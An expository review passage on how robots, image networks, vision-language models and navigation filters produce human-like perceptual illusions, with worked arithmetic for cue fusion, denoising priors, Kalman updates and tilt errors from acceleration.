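Hinz and colleagues used a UR-5, a commercial robot arm, with a camera above it and 117 artificial skin cells on its forearm. They hid the real arm from the camera and started the robot with a wrong estimate of the arm's position. Within five seconds, the estimate had converged on the true position. An experimenter then touched the real arm and a visible fake arm in synchrony, and the estimate drifted sideways towards the fake arm.

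As in people, the drift was substantial at short distances and faded at longer ones. Fixed weights cannot produce this pattern because they make the drift grow with distance. In the worked example, where the fake arm gets 10% of the weight, the drift would grow from 15 mm at 15 cm to 40 mm at 40 cm. Hinz and colleagues avoided this by adding a function that reduces the fake arm's influence as it gets further from the predicted hand position, or as the seen and felt touches get further apart in time. They tuned the function's parameters to the human data.

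The tuning weakens the comparison with people, because it partly determined how quickly the robot's drift fades with distance. The drift itself arises because the robot treats a touch on the fake arm as evidence about its own arm, not because of the tuning. The robot's drift was also much larger at 10 cm than at 15 cm. The box in the human experiment did not allow distances below 15 cm, so a new experiment could test whether this prediction holds for people.

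Hinz and colleagues argue that drift comes from merging the cues, rather than from choosing between one common cause and two separate ones. But a causal inference observer that averages over both possibilities would also place the hand between the two positions, so their results do not rule out causal inference. If the two positions merge, people should also misplace the rubber hand towards their own. This shift was significant at only one of the six distances, perhaps because many participants used visual landmarks to locate the rubber hand.

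### A robot that sees its own hand in the wrong place

Zhao, Lu and Zeng (2023), in *Brain-inspired bodily self-perception model for robot rubber hand illusion*, produced drift without touch or a fake hand. They put a tablet between the camera eye and the hand of an iCub, a humanoid research robot. A camera on the back of the tablet filmed the hand, and the screen showed the picture rotated by one of 15 angles, up to 45 degrees either way. The robot then pointed at a target, and they measured drift as the angle by which it missed.

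| Rotation of the seen hand | Drift |
|---|---|
| 12° | 12° |
| 30° | 24° |
| 45° | 0° |

This robot uses a network of simulated neurons modelled on brain regions, in which each neuron represents an angle. The network outputs the angle whose neuron fires most. At small rotations, the activity from sight and joint sensing overlaps and peaks at the seen angle. At medium rotations, the highest peak lies between the seen and felt angles. At large rotations, there are two separate peaks, and the network outputs the felt angle because its learned connections suppress vision more strongly.

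Drift in people and macaques also grows at first, then levels off or falls once the rotation exceeds about 20 degrees. In simulations, Zhao and colleagues found that less precise joint sensing widened the range of rotations that caused drift. Delaying the picture by 100 milliseconds reduced the drift, and a delay of 500 milliseconds removed it. A hand that looked completely different from the robot's own caused no drift.

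A causal inference observer's errors would change in the same directions, but this network calculates no probabilities. The network's full 12-degree shift would match a reliability-weighted average only if joint sensing had almost no weight. The study therefore shows that a robot can produce a similar pattern of errors without computing an optimal estimate.

The network learned by watching the robot's real hand during random movements. Its resemblance to people is therefore more informative than if it had been fitted to human data. However, Zhao and colleagues fixed many of its connections in advance, and they chose its regions partly because earlier studies had linked them to the illusion. The same conflict could arise outside the laboratory if a camera were knocked out of alignment, because the robot would then see its hand in the wrong place.

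### A robot trained on people's mistakes about sound

The iCub has also reproduced the ventriloquist effect. In *A Neurorobotic Experiment for Crossmodal Conflict Resolution*, Parisi, Barros and colleagues showed 33 people four animated figures sitting around a table. A voice spoke three syllables from the position of one figure. In most conditions a figure moved its lips, an arm or both, but sometimes the voice came from a different figure's position. Each person judged 600 times which figure the voice came from. Their answers shifted towards the moving figure, even when it and the voice were at opposite ends of the screen.

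*Assessing the Contribution of Semantic Congruency to Multisensory Integration and Conflict Resolution* (Fu, Barros and colleagues, 2018) reports a follow-up with 32 people and the same layout, with the outermost figures 66 degrees apart. People were wrong on 7% of trials without a conflict, but on 57% when the conflict involved the two figures on one side of the screen.

Parisi and colleagues built a network with separate parts for sound, faces and body movement. They trained each part to find the true position of its own cue, then trained a final layer to combine the parts, treating the human answers as correct. They made 33 versions, each trained on the answers of 32 people and tested against those of the remaining person. When they put the iCub in front of the same screen, its overall error rate did not differ significantly from the human rate, and it showed a similar visual bias.

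People made the most errors when the conflict involved the central figures, while the robot showed the opposite trend. Parisi and colleagues attribute this difference to the human eye, which, unlike the robot's camera, sees most sharply at the centre of the visual field.

This experiment is weak evidence that combining cues leads to illusions, because the final layer was trained to match people's answers even when they were wrong. A robot that placed a voice at the wrong figure could therefore be doing what its objective rewarded. Parisi and colleagues left open whether the same bias would emerge from exposure to matching sights and sounds alone.

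Jia and colleagues tested sound-locating networks that had learned without human answers. Misleading pictures still made these networks less accurate, so they are more informative here. But they were software, not robots, and they probably used sound poorly instead of combining it optimally with the pictures.

### What robots built to imitate people can show

The robot experiments by Hinz and colleagues and by Parisi and colleagues date from 2018, so physical machines had shown errors of this kind before the 2020 statement by Boyce and colleagues. However, that statement covered only specific-purpose systems, not robots built to respond as people do.

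The experiments show that combining joint readings with a misleading visual cue is enough to make a commercial arm with working sensors misjudge the position of its own hand. They provide little evidence of how often this happens in working products. The experimenters hid the real arm, supplied a convincing substitute or rotated the picture, and a factory robot may rarely encounter such conditions.

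### A controller whose estimate leans towards its goal

A similar error has appeared in a robot controller that was not designed to reproduce an illusion. The controller uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which a system can reduce prediction error by changing its estimate or by acting to change its sensor readings. In *Active inference body perception and action for humanoid robots*, Oliver, Lanillos and Cheng (2019) used this method to make an iCub robot reach for objects. They report that their model predicts involuntary movements when the senses conflict. For example, if a fake arm shifted such a robot's estimate of its arm position, the robot could move its real arm to match.

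Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues (2022), in *Unbiased Active Inference for Classical Control*, explain the cost of using one calculation for both estimation and movement. The standard controller puts the goal where the prior would normally be. In the simplest case, its estimate settles at

estimate = (σg² × reading + σy² × goal) / (σg² + σy²)

where σy² is the variance assigned to the sensor and σg² the variance assigned to the goal. Suppose an obstacle stops a joint at 30 degrees when the goal is 50. With equal variances, the controller estimates that the joint is at 40 degrees. The gap between the reading and the estimate is what drives the motor, so the controller keeps pushing harder against the obstacle. Baioumy and colleagues demonstrated the wrong estimate in simulation, where collisions made it especially clear, and tested an unbiased alternative on a real arm with seven joints.

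Because of the bias, a controller that calculates its sensor's noise from the gap between the reading and the estimate will count the 10-degree gap as noise, even when the sensor is perfect. The gap can also set off false alarms in software that checks for broken sensors.

This error in estimating the arm's position fits the definition of a machine illusion, but it is a case of model mismatch. The prior describes where the arm should go rather than where it is likely to be. *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference* (2021) describes the standard design as a compromise between estimation and control. Baioumy and colleagues reported the problem as "biased state estimation", not as an illusion.

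### Learned policies that misuse joint sensing

Many newer robots use a learned policy, a network that turns sensor readings directly into movements without explicitly estimating arm position. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* that policies with both vision and joint sensing performed 15.8% worse than policies with vision alone. An ideal observer would never do worse on average with an extra cue, because it could ignore the cue.

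To find out when adding joint readings did harm, Lu and colleagues had a vision-only policy carry out a simulated assembly task and replaced its actions for ten time steps with those of the combined policy. The replacement made little difference while the arm was continuing a movement, but performance dropped noticeably when the arm had to locate the next part. Joint readings are compact and quickly reduce the training error, so the network learned too little from the images. It relied on the readings even when it needed to find an object, although they contain no information about where objects are.

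According to *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026), *Re-ViP*, another study of such policies, describes them as following their own internal progress through a task and underusing camera images. These robots give too much weight to joint sensing, whereas a person in a rubber-hand experiment gives too much weight to sight. The robots' error comes from training and is not a by-product of optimal fusion.

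Joint sensing can also protect a policy when the arm is missing from a camera view. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) tested π0.5, a model that controls robots from camera images and written instructions. When the researchers erased the arm and the palm of the gripper from one camera view, the policy succeeded 18.7% of the time without joint sensing and 63.3% with it. Without joint sensing, the policy evidently relied on seeing the arm, so a displaced image of the arm might mislead it. A direct test would be to rotate or shift that image, as Zhao and colleagues did with the iCub, and measure where the robot reached.

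## Visual illusions in image networks and vision-language models

Most of the errors described so far involved two senses, but a single picture also contains many cues. The brightness of one part is evidence about the brightness of neighbouring parts, and a network that has learned this from photographs can misjudge a patch because of its surroundings. People make similar errors, such as seeing two identical grey squares as different when one lies on a white background and the other on a black one.

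### How a denoising network learns a prior

To train a denoising network, engineers add random noise to clean photographs and adjust the network to minimise the difference between its outputs and the originals, usually measured as mean squared error. The posterior mean minimises that error, so training pushes the network's outputs towards it for photographs like those in the training set. The network's prior is implicit in its trained weights.

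Two neighbouring pixels are enough to show how this can shift a grey patch. Suppose that brightness runs from 0 to 255 and varies around its average with an SD of 50. Neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.9, and noise with an SD of 25 affects each pixel independently. If everything is Gaussian, and y₁ and y₂ are the measured differences from average brightness, the posterior mean for the first pixel is

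estimate = 0.58 × y₁ + 0.30 × y₂

The lowest mean squared error possible with the first pixel alone is 500, and giving the neighbour some weight reduces the error to 366. But a pixel of average brightness then comes out 15 levels too bright beside a neighbour 50 levels above average and 15 levels too dark beside one 50 levels below, so two identical greys differ by 30 levels in the output.

A shift towards the surroundings is called assimilation, and a shift away from them is called contrast. The grey squares on white and black are a case of contrast, so the shift in this example is in the wrong direction for them. A network that removes blur can produce contrast, because blur mixes light from the surroundings into a patch and the network has to subtract it.

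If the picture had no noise, the two weights would be 1 and 0 and the shift would disappear. An ideal denoiser that could detect that a picture was clean would therefore leave it unchanged.

### Brightness and colour

Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained six small networks, three with two hidden layers and three with four, to remove noise, blur or both from photographs. They then showed the networks five classic brightness illusions and a coloured version of each. Most of these patterns contain two identical targets that look different to people, so the researchers compared each network's outputs at the two targets.

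In about 80% of cases, the small networks shifted the targets in the same direction as people do. Some shifts were large. In one coloured pattern, both targets had a green value of 1.0, but a two-layer denoiser output 0.38 for one and 0.76 for the other.

A published 17-layer denoiser output 0.98 for both targets and hardly changed most of the other patterns. It also removed noise much better than the small networks, with an error of 2% of the clean signal compared with their 10–11%. Gomez-Villa and colleagues suggest that it shows almost no illusion because the test patterns contain no noise. A single linear formula accounts for about 95% of the small networks' response, compared with 40% of the deep network's, so the small networks behave much like a fixed filter and seem to correct for noise even when there is none. On this account, their illusions come from a limited ability to adapt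 to the image, and a better approximation to optimal inference would remove them.

The small networks also differed from people in a simulated colour-matching experiment. A person looks at a coloured patch on a red, green or blue surround and finds the colour that looks the same on a neutral background. For a network, the researchers searched for the colour that produced the same output. People's matches showed contrast, but all six small networks showed assimilation. The shifts in the four-layer networks were about as large as in people but in the opposite direction. The 17-layer network had the smallest shifts, and some of them were in the human direction.

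The experiment gives some evidence that the training task affects which illusions a network reproduces. In the Chevreul illusion, people see lighter and darker edges on uniform bands. All four networks trained to remove blur reproduced the grey version of this illusion, and neither of the two trained only to remove noise did, although their structures were the same. The experiment doesn't show what an untrained network would do, because all seven networks were trained on photographs.

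Exaggerated edges can also be useful. Yang and colleagues describe how a similar effect in human vision, Mach bands, helps radiologists see subtle differences between neighbouring tissues.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model is a denoiser trained at many noise levels, and it generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many steps. *The Art of Deception* (2024) reports human-like shifts of brightness and colour in the internal representations of such models. The study also used text-to-image models to generate new illusions within realistic pictures, and these illusions fooled people too. This is a harder test than reproducing known illusions, because the model has to predict an effect on people that nobody has yet observed.

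According to *The Art of Deception*, illusions arise when an observer used to certain image statistics sees an unusual picture. If so, the observer's model can be right for ordinary scenes and still be wrong about a pattern designed to be atypical.

Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, examined the implicit priors more directly. He added noise to a picture and measured the error each of 25 image and video generators made in predicting what to remove or restore. A larger error suggests the model treats the picture as less probable. Raw errors mostly reflect how complicated a picture is, and deleting a shadow can lower the error even though it makes the scene less natural. Fukiage therefore compared pairs of pictures with nearly the same content. In one set he turned the eyes and mouth of a face upside down, and in the other he changed the shadows,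 reflections or direction of light in a rendered scene.

In the Thatcher effect, people find the altered face grotesque when it is upright but hardly notice the change when the whole face is upside down. The generators' errors followed the same pattern. Across individual pairs, the best correlation between a generator's errors and human ratings of naturalness was 0.84 for faces and 0.64 for scenes. The top generators matched people better than 12 image-recognition networks and ten standard measures of image quality did. They matched people less well on the colour of reflections, where people stayed sensitive to small mismatches in hue.

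These correlations support the idea that networks learn expectations similar to ours, but they don't show that the expectations cause any particular illusion, because Fukiage measured how improbable a picture was under the model, not whether the model misjudged anything in it.

### Motion in still pictures

In the "rotating snakes" pattern, rings of coloured segments seem to turn although the picture is still. *Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans* (Sinapayen and Watanabe, 2025) describes a 2018 experiment with PredNet, a network that predicts the next frame of a video. PredNet had learned from first-person video of people visiting an amusement park. When shown the rotating snakes, it predicted rotation. It predicted no motion for a version with swapped colours, which people don't see as moving either.

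Sinapayen and Watanabe then used PredNet to create new illusions. A program generated patterns of rings. PredNet received each pattern as 20 identical frames and predicted what came next. Standard motion-tracking software measured any movement between the pattern and the prediction. The program kept the highest-scoring patterns, changed them at random and repeated the process.

In the experiment, 293 people rated the motion they saw in ten pictures, including two illusions designed by humans, and each person's ratings were scaled so that their highest was 1. Of the two human designs, the rotating snakes had a median rating of 1 and the Fraser-Wilcox illusion, an older pattern, had 0.25. The program's best grey patterns fell between the two. Its colour patterns had a median of 0, although about a third of people saw some motion in them. People saw no motion in a control picture for which PredNet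 predicted none.

PredNet also did not reliably predict the kind of motion people saw. It predicted that some patterns would expand or shrink, but participants mostly saw rotation, and a majority saw the predicted motion in only one picture. In earlier trials, PredNet had predicted motion in pictures that looked still to people, so Sinapayen and Watanabe changed the scoring rule by trial and error, for example to require many small movements in consistent directions. The success of the final patterns therefore depends partly on the researchers' knowledge of what works on people.

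The correct prediction after 20 identical frames is another identical frame, so PredNet makes a real error. Sinapayen and Watanabe see this as support for predictive coding, the theory that brains constantly predict their input and learn from the errors. A simpler possible explanation is that the camera in first-person video is nearly always moving, so the training data contains few still scenes. That would be a mismatch between the training video and the test. Its effect is the opposite of that of the slow-motion prior, which makes moving things seem slower. The swapped colours show that the details of the pattern matter. Separating the effect of the video from that of PredNet's design would require testing an untrained PredNet, or a different kind of network trained on the same video.

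### Contours that are not there

Pang, O'May and colleagues (2021) separated the effects of training from those of design in *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours*. They used the Kanizsa square, four discs with a notch cut out of each. When the notches face inwards, people see the corners and edges of a square, and its inside looks brighter than the background if the discs are dark.

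Their network has three layers and processes a picture over many steps. At each step, one correction moves a layer's activity towards what the layer above predicts, much as a prior would. Another makes the activity better explain the layer below, which brings it closer to the evidence in the picture. The network first learned to reconstruct natural photographs, then to tell real squares from notched discs in random orientations. It never saw the illusion during training. The table shows the average probability it assigned to "square" at test, alongside the same figure for ordinary feedforward networks, which process a picture in a single pass.

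| Network | Real square | Notches facing in | Notches facing out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three feedforward networks | 0.999 | 0.002–0.003 | 0.002 |
| Feedback network, first step | 0.981 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Feedback network, step 100 | 1.000 | 0.478 | 0.201 |

The feedback network began with the physically correct answer and moved away from it as processing continued. Two of the feedforward networks had about as many parameters as the feedback network, so size does not explain the difference. The feedback network's reconstruction of the picture also showed a slight change in brightness inside the illusory square, about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.3 to 0.6 for a real square.

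When Pang and colleagues switched off the feedback, the illusion disappeared, and retraining the network without feedback did not bring it back. Strengthening the correction towards the evidence weakened the illusion. A network trained only on drawings of squares and discs treated inward and outward notches alike. The illusion therefore depended on both feedback and training on the statistics of natural images.

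The network's responses only partly match human perception. The probability it assigned to a square stayed below one half, which may be reasonable, since people know that no square is there. But it also assigned a probability of 0.2 when the notches faced outwards, where people see no square.

### When the textbook answer is wrong

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, can also go wrong because their training data include famous illusions together with the explanations. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, a circle among large circles looks smaller than an equal circle among small ones, and textbooks explain that the two are the same size. A model that answers "the same size" may have compared the circles or recognised the figure. Yang and colleagues show that GPT-4o and Qwen misclassified a picture of two arcs of different lengths as a genuine illusion,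 denying the difference between them. People who fall for an illusion make the opposite error and see a difference that is absent.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, built VI-Probe to test whether a model compares the parts of an image or recognizes a familiar illusion. The test covers 27 illusions. Each original image has altered copies containing a real difference, at one of ten strengths, that makes the textbook answer false. The originals and altered copies also have matched versions without the inducers, the parts that cause the illusion, such as surrounding circles. If a model detects a difference without the inducers but misses it with them, poor visual ability cannot fully explain the error.

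Every question came in two opposite forms, such as "are they the same?" and "are they different?", and a model had to get both right, so random guessing would score 25%. The table shows six of the 15 models.

| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original without inducers | Altered without inducers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5% | 20.9% | 92.1% | 50.2% |
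| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.2% | 17.8% | 91.7% | 23.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% |

The top four models each average close to 48% across the first two columns, but they behave differently. A model that always said "the same" would average 50%, scoring 100% on the originals and zero on the altered pictures, and GPT-5 came close to doing this.

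Sun and colleagues compare how much each model's accuracy drops from original to altered pictures, with and without the inducers. GPT-5's accuracy drops 87 points with the inducers and 44 without them, a ratio of almost 2, which they interpret as memory overriding sight. Claude Opus 4.1 has a ratio of about 1, which they describe as competition between memory and sight. The Qwen models have ratios below 1 and do badly on altered pictures even without the inducers, which suggests weak vision.

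These labels oversimplify a little. About half of GPT-5's drop remained without the inducers, so it also had a general tendency to answer "the same". Its accuracy on altered pictures without inducers fell from about 70% to 25% as the alteration became stronger, although a larger difference should be easier to see. Neither memory nor weak vision obviously explains this decline.

### Asking what is there and how it looks

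VI-Probe tested models from 2025. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested two newer ones, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, with extended reasoning ("thinking") off and on. He drew 300 new pictures based on 25 illusions, some showing the standard illusion, some with the inducers reversed, and some with them removed. He asked about them at eight levels of instruction, from a false hint to a statement of the right answer, and collected 460,800 answers. At one level he asked which line, for instance, is *actually* longer, and at the others which *looks* longer.

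| | Haiku 5.5 | Haiku 5.5, thinking | Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion answers, asked for the physical fact | 13% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Illusion answers, told the truth and asked how it looks | 71% | 81% | 89% | 87% |
| Illusions (of 25) where the picture drove this effect | 6 | 14 | 13 | 16 |
| Found a real 10% difference without inducers | 77% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

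The first row's large apparent improvement over VI-Probe comes from a test that isn't equivalent. In Watanabe's pictures with inducers, the physically correct answer was always the textbook one, and the real 10% differences appeared only in pictures without inducers. A model that recognised each figure and recited the textbook explanation would therefore also have done well. The study doesn't show whether the newer models would notice a real difference inside a famous illusion, which GPT-5 failed to do.

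The second row may overstate the illusions, because the models were told that the lines were equal and then asked "Even so, which line looks longer?", which encourages them to pick one. Watanabe looked only at answers that named a side. Reversing the inducers moves the illusion to the other side, so a model with only a bias toward "top" would name the illusory side half the time. Sonnet with thinking named it in 85% of these answers, while Haiku without thinking was near chance at 55%.

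A false hint gave a similar result. When told that the side opposite the illusion was slightly larger, the models still mostly named the illusory side. On pictures without inducers, where the hint named a side at random, Sonnet followed it in about 84% of the answers that named a side. The inducers evidently influenced Sonnet more than the hint did.

Other answers depended on recognising the figure. The models still said that the Kanizsa discs contained a triangle in 90–100% of answers when the notches were turned outwards. They also said that two motion illusions moved in at least 94% of answers after Watanabe had removed the feature that makes them seem to move. Results for the rotating snakes were mixed. All the models usually said that a version which looks still to people was rotating. But on the real illusion and its reversal, Sonnet with thinking named the direction that people would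 see in 99% of the answers that gave a direction, while Haiku mostly gave the same direction for both.

### A misperception or a remembered answer

If the model misperceives the image, its visual features are distorted, as they are in the small denoising networks. Alternatively, the features may be intact and the model may be answering from memory. Better image processing would help in the first case but not necessarily in the second.

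Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, give evidence that models answer from memory. They let Gemini models draw on a picture before answering. To check whether a line was straight, a model would draw a straight reference line beside it, usually in the right place. The picture then clearly showed the target line curving away from the reference, yet the model often concluded that it was straight. Wang and Wang attribute this to the training data, in which nearly every picture that looks like an illusion is a genuine illusion. They add that people can be fooled in either direction, while the models they tested erred towards the textbook answer.

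An accurate prior could justify some of these errors. If 99% of the illusion-like pictures in the training data were genuine and the visual evidence favoured "different" by 20 to 1, the posterior for "the same" would still be 83%. VI-Probe would then be a case of model mismatch, like the conference unit in a room where both people talk equally often. But if the evidence favoured "different" by 1,000 to 1, the posterior would fall to 9%, so a system that used the evidence properly would change its answer once the difference was obvious. GPT-5's accuracy on altered illusions stayed between 0% and 5% at every strength. A strong prior alone can't explain this, so the model must also have given the picture too little weight.

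Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On illusions of size, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 64 percentage points on altered pictures and fell by 84 on the originals. They interpret the gain as evidence that GPT-5 can see the difference when it doesn't rely on memory. But a model that could see the difference and wasn't relying on memory should do well on both kinds of picture. GPT-5's accuracy on the originals fell by 84 points, so it can have been right on at most 16% of them after the instruction. It seems largely to have switched from answering "the same" to answering "different".

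Memory does not explain all the results either. The smallest Qwen model often gave the same answer to opposite questions, so it had a problem unrelated to vision. In Watanabe's study, many of Sonnet's answers reversed when the inducers were reversed, as they would if the model misperceived the figures. Watanabe points out that the models may equally have learned how people describe such figures. A model that has learned which arrangement makes a line look longer could apply that rule to a picture it represents accurately. Verbal answers can't distinguish these two possibilities, so researchers would have to examine the model's internal visual features.

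Models can rely less on memory when the pictures are unfamiliar. In *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) collected 650 unedited photographs of real scenes that people misread, such as a shadow that looks like an object. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 61.4% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 59.2%. Letting the models think before answering did not consistently help. But the photographs have no altered versions to compare them with, so we can't tell from these scores how many of the errors were human-like misperceptions.

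### What restored accuracy in the 2026 challenge

DataCV, a competition at a 2026 computer vision conference, based one of its tasks on VI-Probe. Entrants had to answer yes-or-no questions about original and altered illusions without retraining a model. The rules also banned programs that simply measure the picture, an obvious way to answer questions about lengths and angles.

Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, reached 90.5% on the 630 test pictures with Claude Opus 4.6. Their system used keywords in the question to identify the type of illusion, then changed the picture to weaken it:

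- **Size:** It cut out the two shapes, mirrored one half of the picture and laid it over the other. Unequal shapes leave a visible ring.
- **Colour:** It cropped the two patches and placed them side by side on neutral grey.
- **Alignment:** It extended a partly hidden line with dashes, so that the model only had to see whether the dashes met the other end.

A prompt told the model what to look for, and the system took the majority of five answers.

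The score was 98.6% on original pictures and 82.4% on altered ones. An early version with simple processing and a simple prompt had scored 56.7%. Better processing, with reference lines and highlighted targets, raised this to 73.1%, and the new prompts and voting added the remaining 17 points. Voting probably contributed little of that because, as with the conference unit, repetition removes only random errors. On a sample of the test pictures, five votes added 3.4 points over a single answer, and nine votes added only 3.7.

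Some of the gain may come from tuning the model's answers to the test. For one length illusion, the model was prompted to answer "not equal" only if the difference was "truly dramatic". This protects its score on original pictures but makes it more likely to miss small differences in altered ones. Zha and colleagues acknowledge that their processing may overcorrect altered pictures.

The full system scored 98.4% on a sample of 63 pictures, well above the simpler methods it was compared with. Asking Claude directly scored 62.8%, asking it to reason step by step scored 68.6%, and sharpening the picture and increasing its contrast scored 74.5%. These scores suggest that changing the picture helps more than changing the prompt. But the simpler methods may not have been tested on the same pictures as the full system, because each of their scores corresponds to a whole number of correct answers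 out of 51, not 63.

An entry that relied on prompts alone scored much lower. In *Beyond Shortcuts*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) told a model not to estimate lengths or angles, to separate the targets from the background and to question its first answer. It scored 69.0% overall, with 70.5% on originals and 67.6% on altered pictures. Guo and colleagues and Zha and colleagues both claim second place, yet the top score on the leaderboard printed in *Beyond Shortcuts* is 71.7%. The two papers must be referring to different rankings, so comparing their scores may not be fair.

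Wang and Wang took a third approach by giving Gemini drawing tools. They report that accuracy held steady when the test included new variants of an illusion, but they publish no accuracy figures, so the size of any gain is unknown. Since the models often ignored what their own drawings showed, tools that only add evidence may do little for a model that underweights it. Zha and colleagues went further by removing much of what made the picture recognisable as an illusion.

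None of the three entries reports how its method affects accuracy on ordinary pictures. VI-Probe gives some reason to expect a loss, because aids that helped on one kind of picture often hurt on another. Adding grids and alignment marks improved accuracy on original illusions for 13 of the 15 models but lowered it on altered ones for most of them. Wang and Wang also found that image compression could give two identical patches slightly different colour values, which sometimes led a model to report a difference that was not in the original picture. Ordinary photographs are often compressed too. The system by Zha and colleagues picks its processing by keyword, so it could mistake an everyday question about colour or size for one about an illusion, and crop or recolour a picture that needed no correction.

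## Errors of the same kind in deployed systems

A moving vehicle's navigation software has to estimate position, speed and tilt many times a second, so it combines each new reading with a prediction based on earlier ones. It usually does this with a Kalman filter. *A unified internal model theory to resolve the paradox* (Laurens and Angelaki, 2017) describes the filter as the simplest and most common technique for optimal estimation of a changing state. The filter applies the fusion formula at every time step, with the prediction in place of one of the cues.

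### How a Kalman filter works

Suppose a lander's last altitude estimate was 1,000 m, with a variance of 12 square metres. Its inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, indicate that it has since dropped 50 m. These sensors have errors of their own, which add a variance of 4. The filter first predicts the new altitude:

predicted altitude = 1,000 − 50 = 950

predicted variance = 12 + 4 = 16

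An altimeter with a noise variance of 48 then reads 960 m. The filter computes the innovation and the gain, which is the weight that the innovation receives:

innovation = 960 − 950 = 10

gain = 16 / (16 + 48) = 0.25

Finally it updates the estimate and its variance:

new estimate = 950 + 0.25 × 10 = 952.5

new variance = (1 − 0.25) × 16 = 12

The fusion formula gives the same answer, with weights of 0.75 for the prediction and 0.25 for the altimeter. *State Estimation* (2026) describes the update as a weighted average of two estimates. *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* (2017) builds the whole method from the problem of combining two noisy temperature readings.

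A real filter tracks several quantities, so the variances become matrices. *Speeding up backpropagation of gradients through the Kalman filter via closed-form expressions* (2023) gives the general gain as K = PHᵀS⁻¹, where P is the predicted covariance, S is the covariance of the innovation, and H converts a state into the sensor readings expected in that state. An altimeter reading can therefore correct the estimated speed as well as the estimated altitude, because errors in the two estimates are related.

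The variances do not depend on the readings, as with the fusion formula. In the example, the variance returns to 12, so the gain stays at 0.25 and the filter outputs an SD of about 3.5 m after every reading.

Even with a correct model, the filter makes the kind of error expected from shrinkage. The added variance of 4 allows for unmeasured movements with an SD of 2 m. An extra drop of 6 m is therefore rare but possible under the model. If it happens, the next estimate will be 4.5 m too high on average, because the filter treats three quarters of the gap as altimeter noise. Each later reading removes a quarter of the remaining error.

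Errors are larger and last longer when an assumption is false. A Kalman filter assumes a rule for how the state changes, a rule for what each sensor should read, and a noise variance for each rule.

### Acceleration mistaken for tilt

A common way to estimate tilt relies on a false assumption about what an accelerometer measures. An accelerometer at rest registers the upward push that holds it against gravity, 9.81 m/s². When the nose of the vehicle points up, part of that push falls along the forward axis, so the software can calculate the pitch:

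pitch = arctan(forward reading / upward reading)

If the vehicle is level but accelerates forward at 2 m/s², the forward axis reads 2 and the upward axis reads 9.81. The formula then gives arctan(2/9.81), or 11.5° nose-up. The total force is only about 2% greater than gravity, and vibration can easily hide that difference.

Designers therefore combine the accelerometer with gyroscopes, which measure how fast the vehicle rotates. Adding up the rotation gives a smooth estimate of pitch, but small gyroscope errors accumulate. A complementary filter uses the gyroscopes for short-term changes and moves the estimate slowly towards the accelerometer's answer:

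new estimate = (1 − k) × (old estimate + rotation since then) + k × accelerometer pitch

This has the same form as the Kalman update, with k as a fixed gain. If readings arrive every 0.01 seconds and k is 0.001, the blending constant T is 0.01/0.001, or 10 seconds. Under steady acceleration, with no actual rotation, the error after t seconds is

error = 11.5° × (1 − e^(−t/T))

After 5 seconds this comes to 4.5°. A longer blending constant would reduce the error but give gyroscope faults more time to accumulate. The last column of the table shows the steady error from a gyroscope that wrongly reports a rotation of 0.05° per second.

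| Blending constant | Error after 5 s of acceleration | Error after 30 s | Error from gyroscope drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 10.6° | 11.5° | 0.1° |
| 10 s | 4.5° | 10.9° | 0.5° |
| 60 s | 0.9° | 4.5° | 3.0° |

A car accelerating from rest at 2 m/s² reaches 36 km/h in five seconds. If it used the 4.5° estimate to interpret forward-camera images, it would place an object 50 m ahead almost 4 m too high.

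The filter's reported uncertainty would not reveal the error. A Kalman filter with the same gain and an accelerometer noise of 1° reports an SD of about 0.03°, so after 5 seconds the estimate is wrong by more than 140 times its reported SD. But the first innovation, at 11.5°, is far larger than the model predicts. A filter that discarded such readings would do well here, because the gyroscopes alone would correctly show no change in pitch.

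Engineers know well that acceleration can cause errors in tilt estimates. The survey *Efficient Attitude Estimators* (2020) describes a filter that assumes linear acceleration averages zero, which is true of most vehicles most of the time. Prolonged acceleration can make its estimates unacceptable, but the filter recovers quickly afterwards. *Autonomous Quadrotor Flight despite Rotor Failure with Onboard Vision Sensors* (2021) studies a drone that spins rapidly after losing a rotor. The accelerometer registers a steady sideways acceleration, both because the drone's centre of gravity moves in a circle and because the sensor is not at the centre of gravity. At three turns a second, a sensor 2 cm off the axis would register about 7 m/s², and the standard formula would convert this to a tilt of 36°. The study's modified filter estimates the accelerations caused by spinning and accounts for them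 before calculating tilt.

Pilots make the same error in the somatogravic illusion, in which forward acceleration feels like a climb because the otoliths, the inner ear's acceleration sensors, cannot distinguish acceleration from gravity. The review *Spatial disorientation and countermeasure training for next-generation aircraft* reports that pilots have responded by pushing the nose down and have hit the ground or water.

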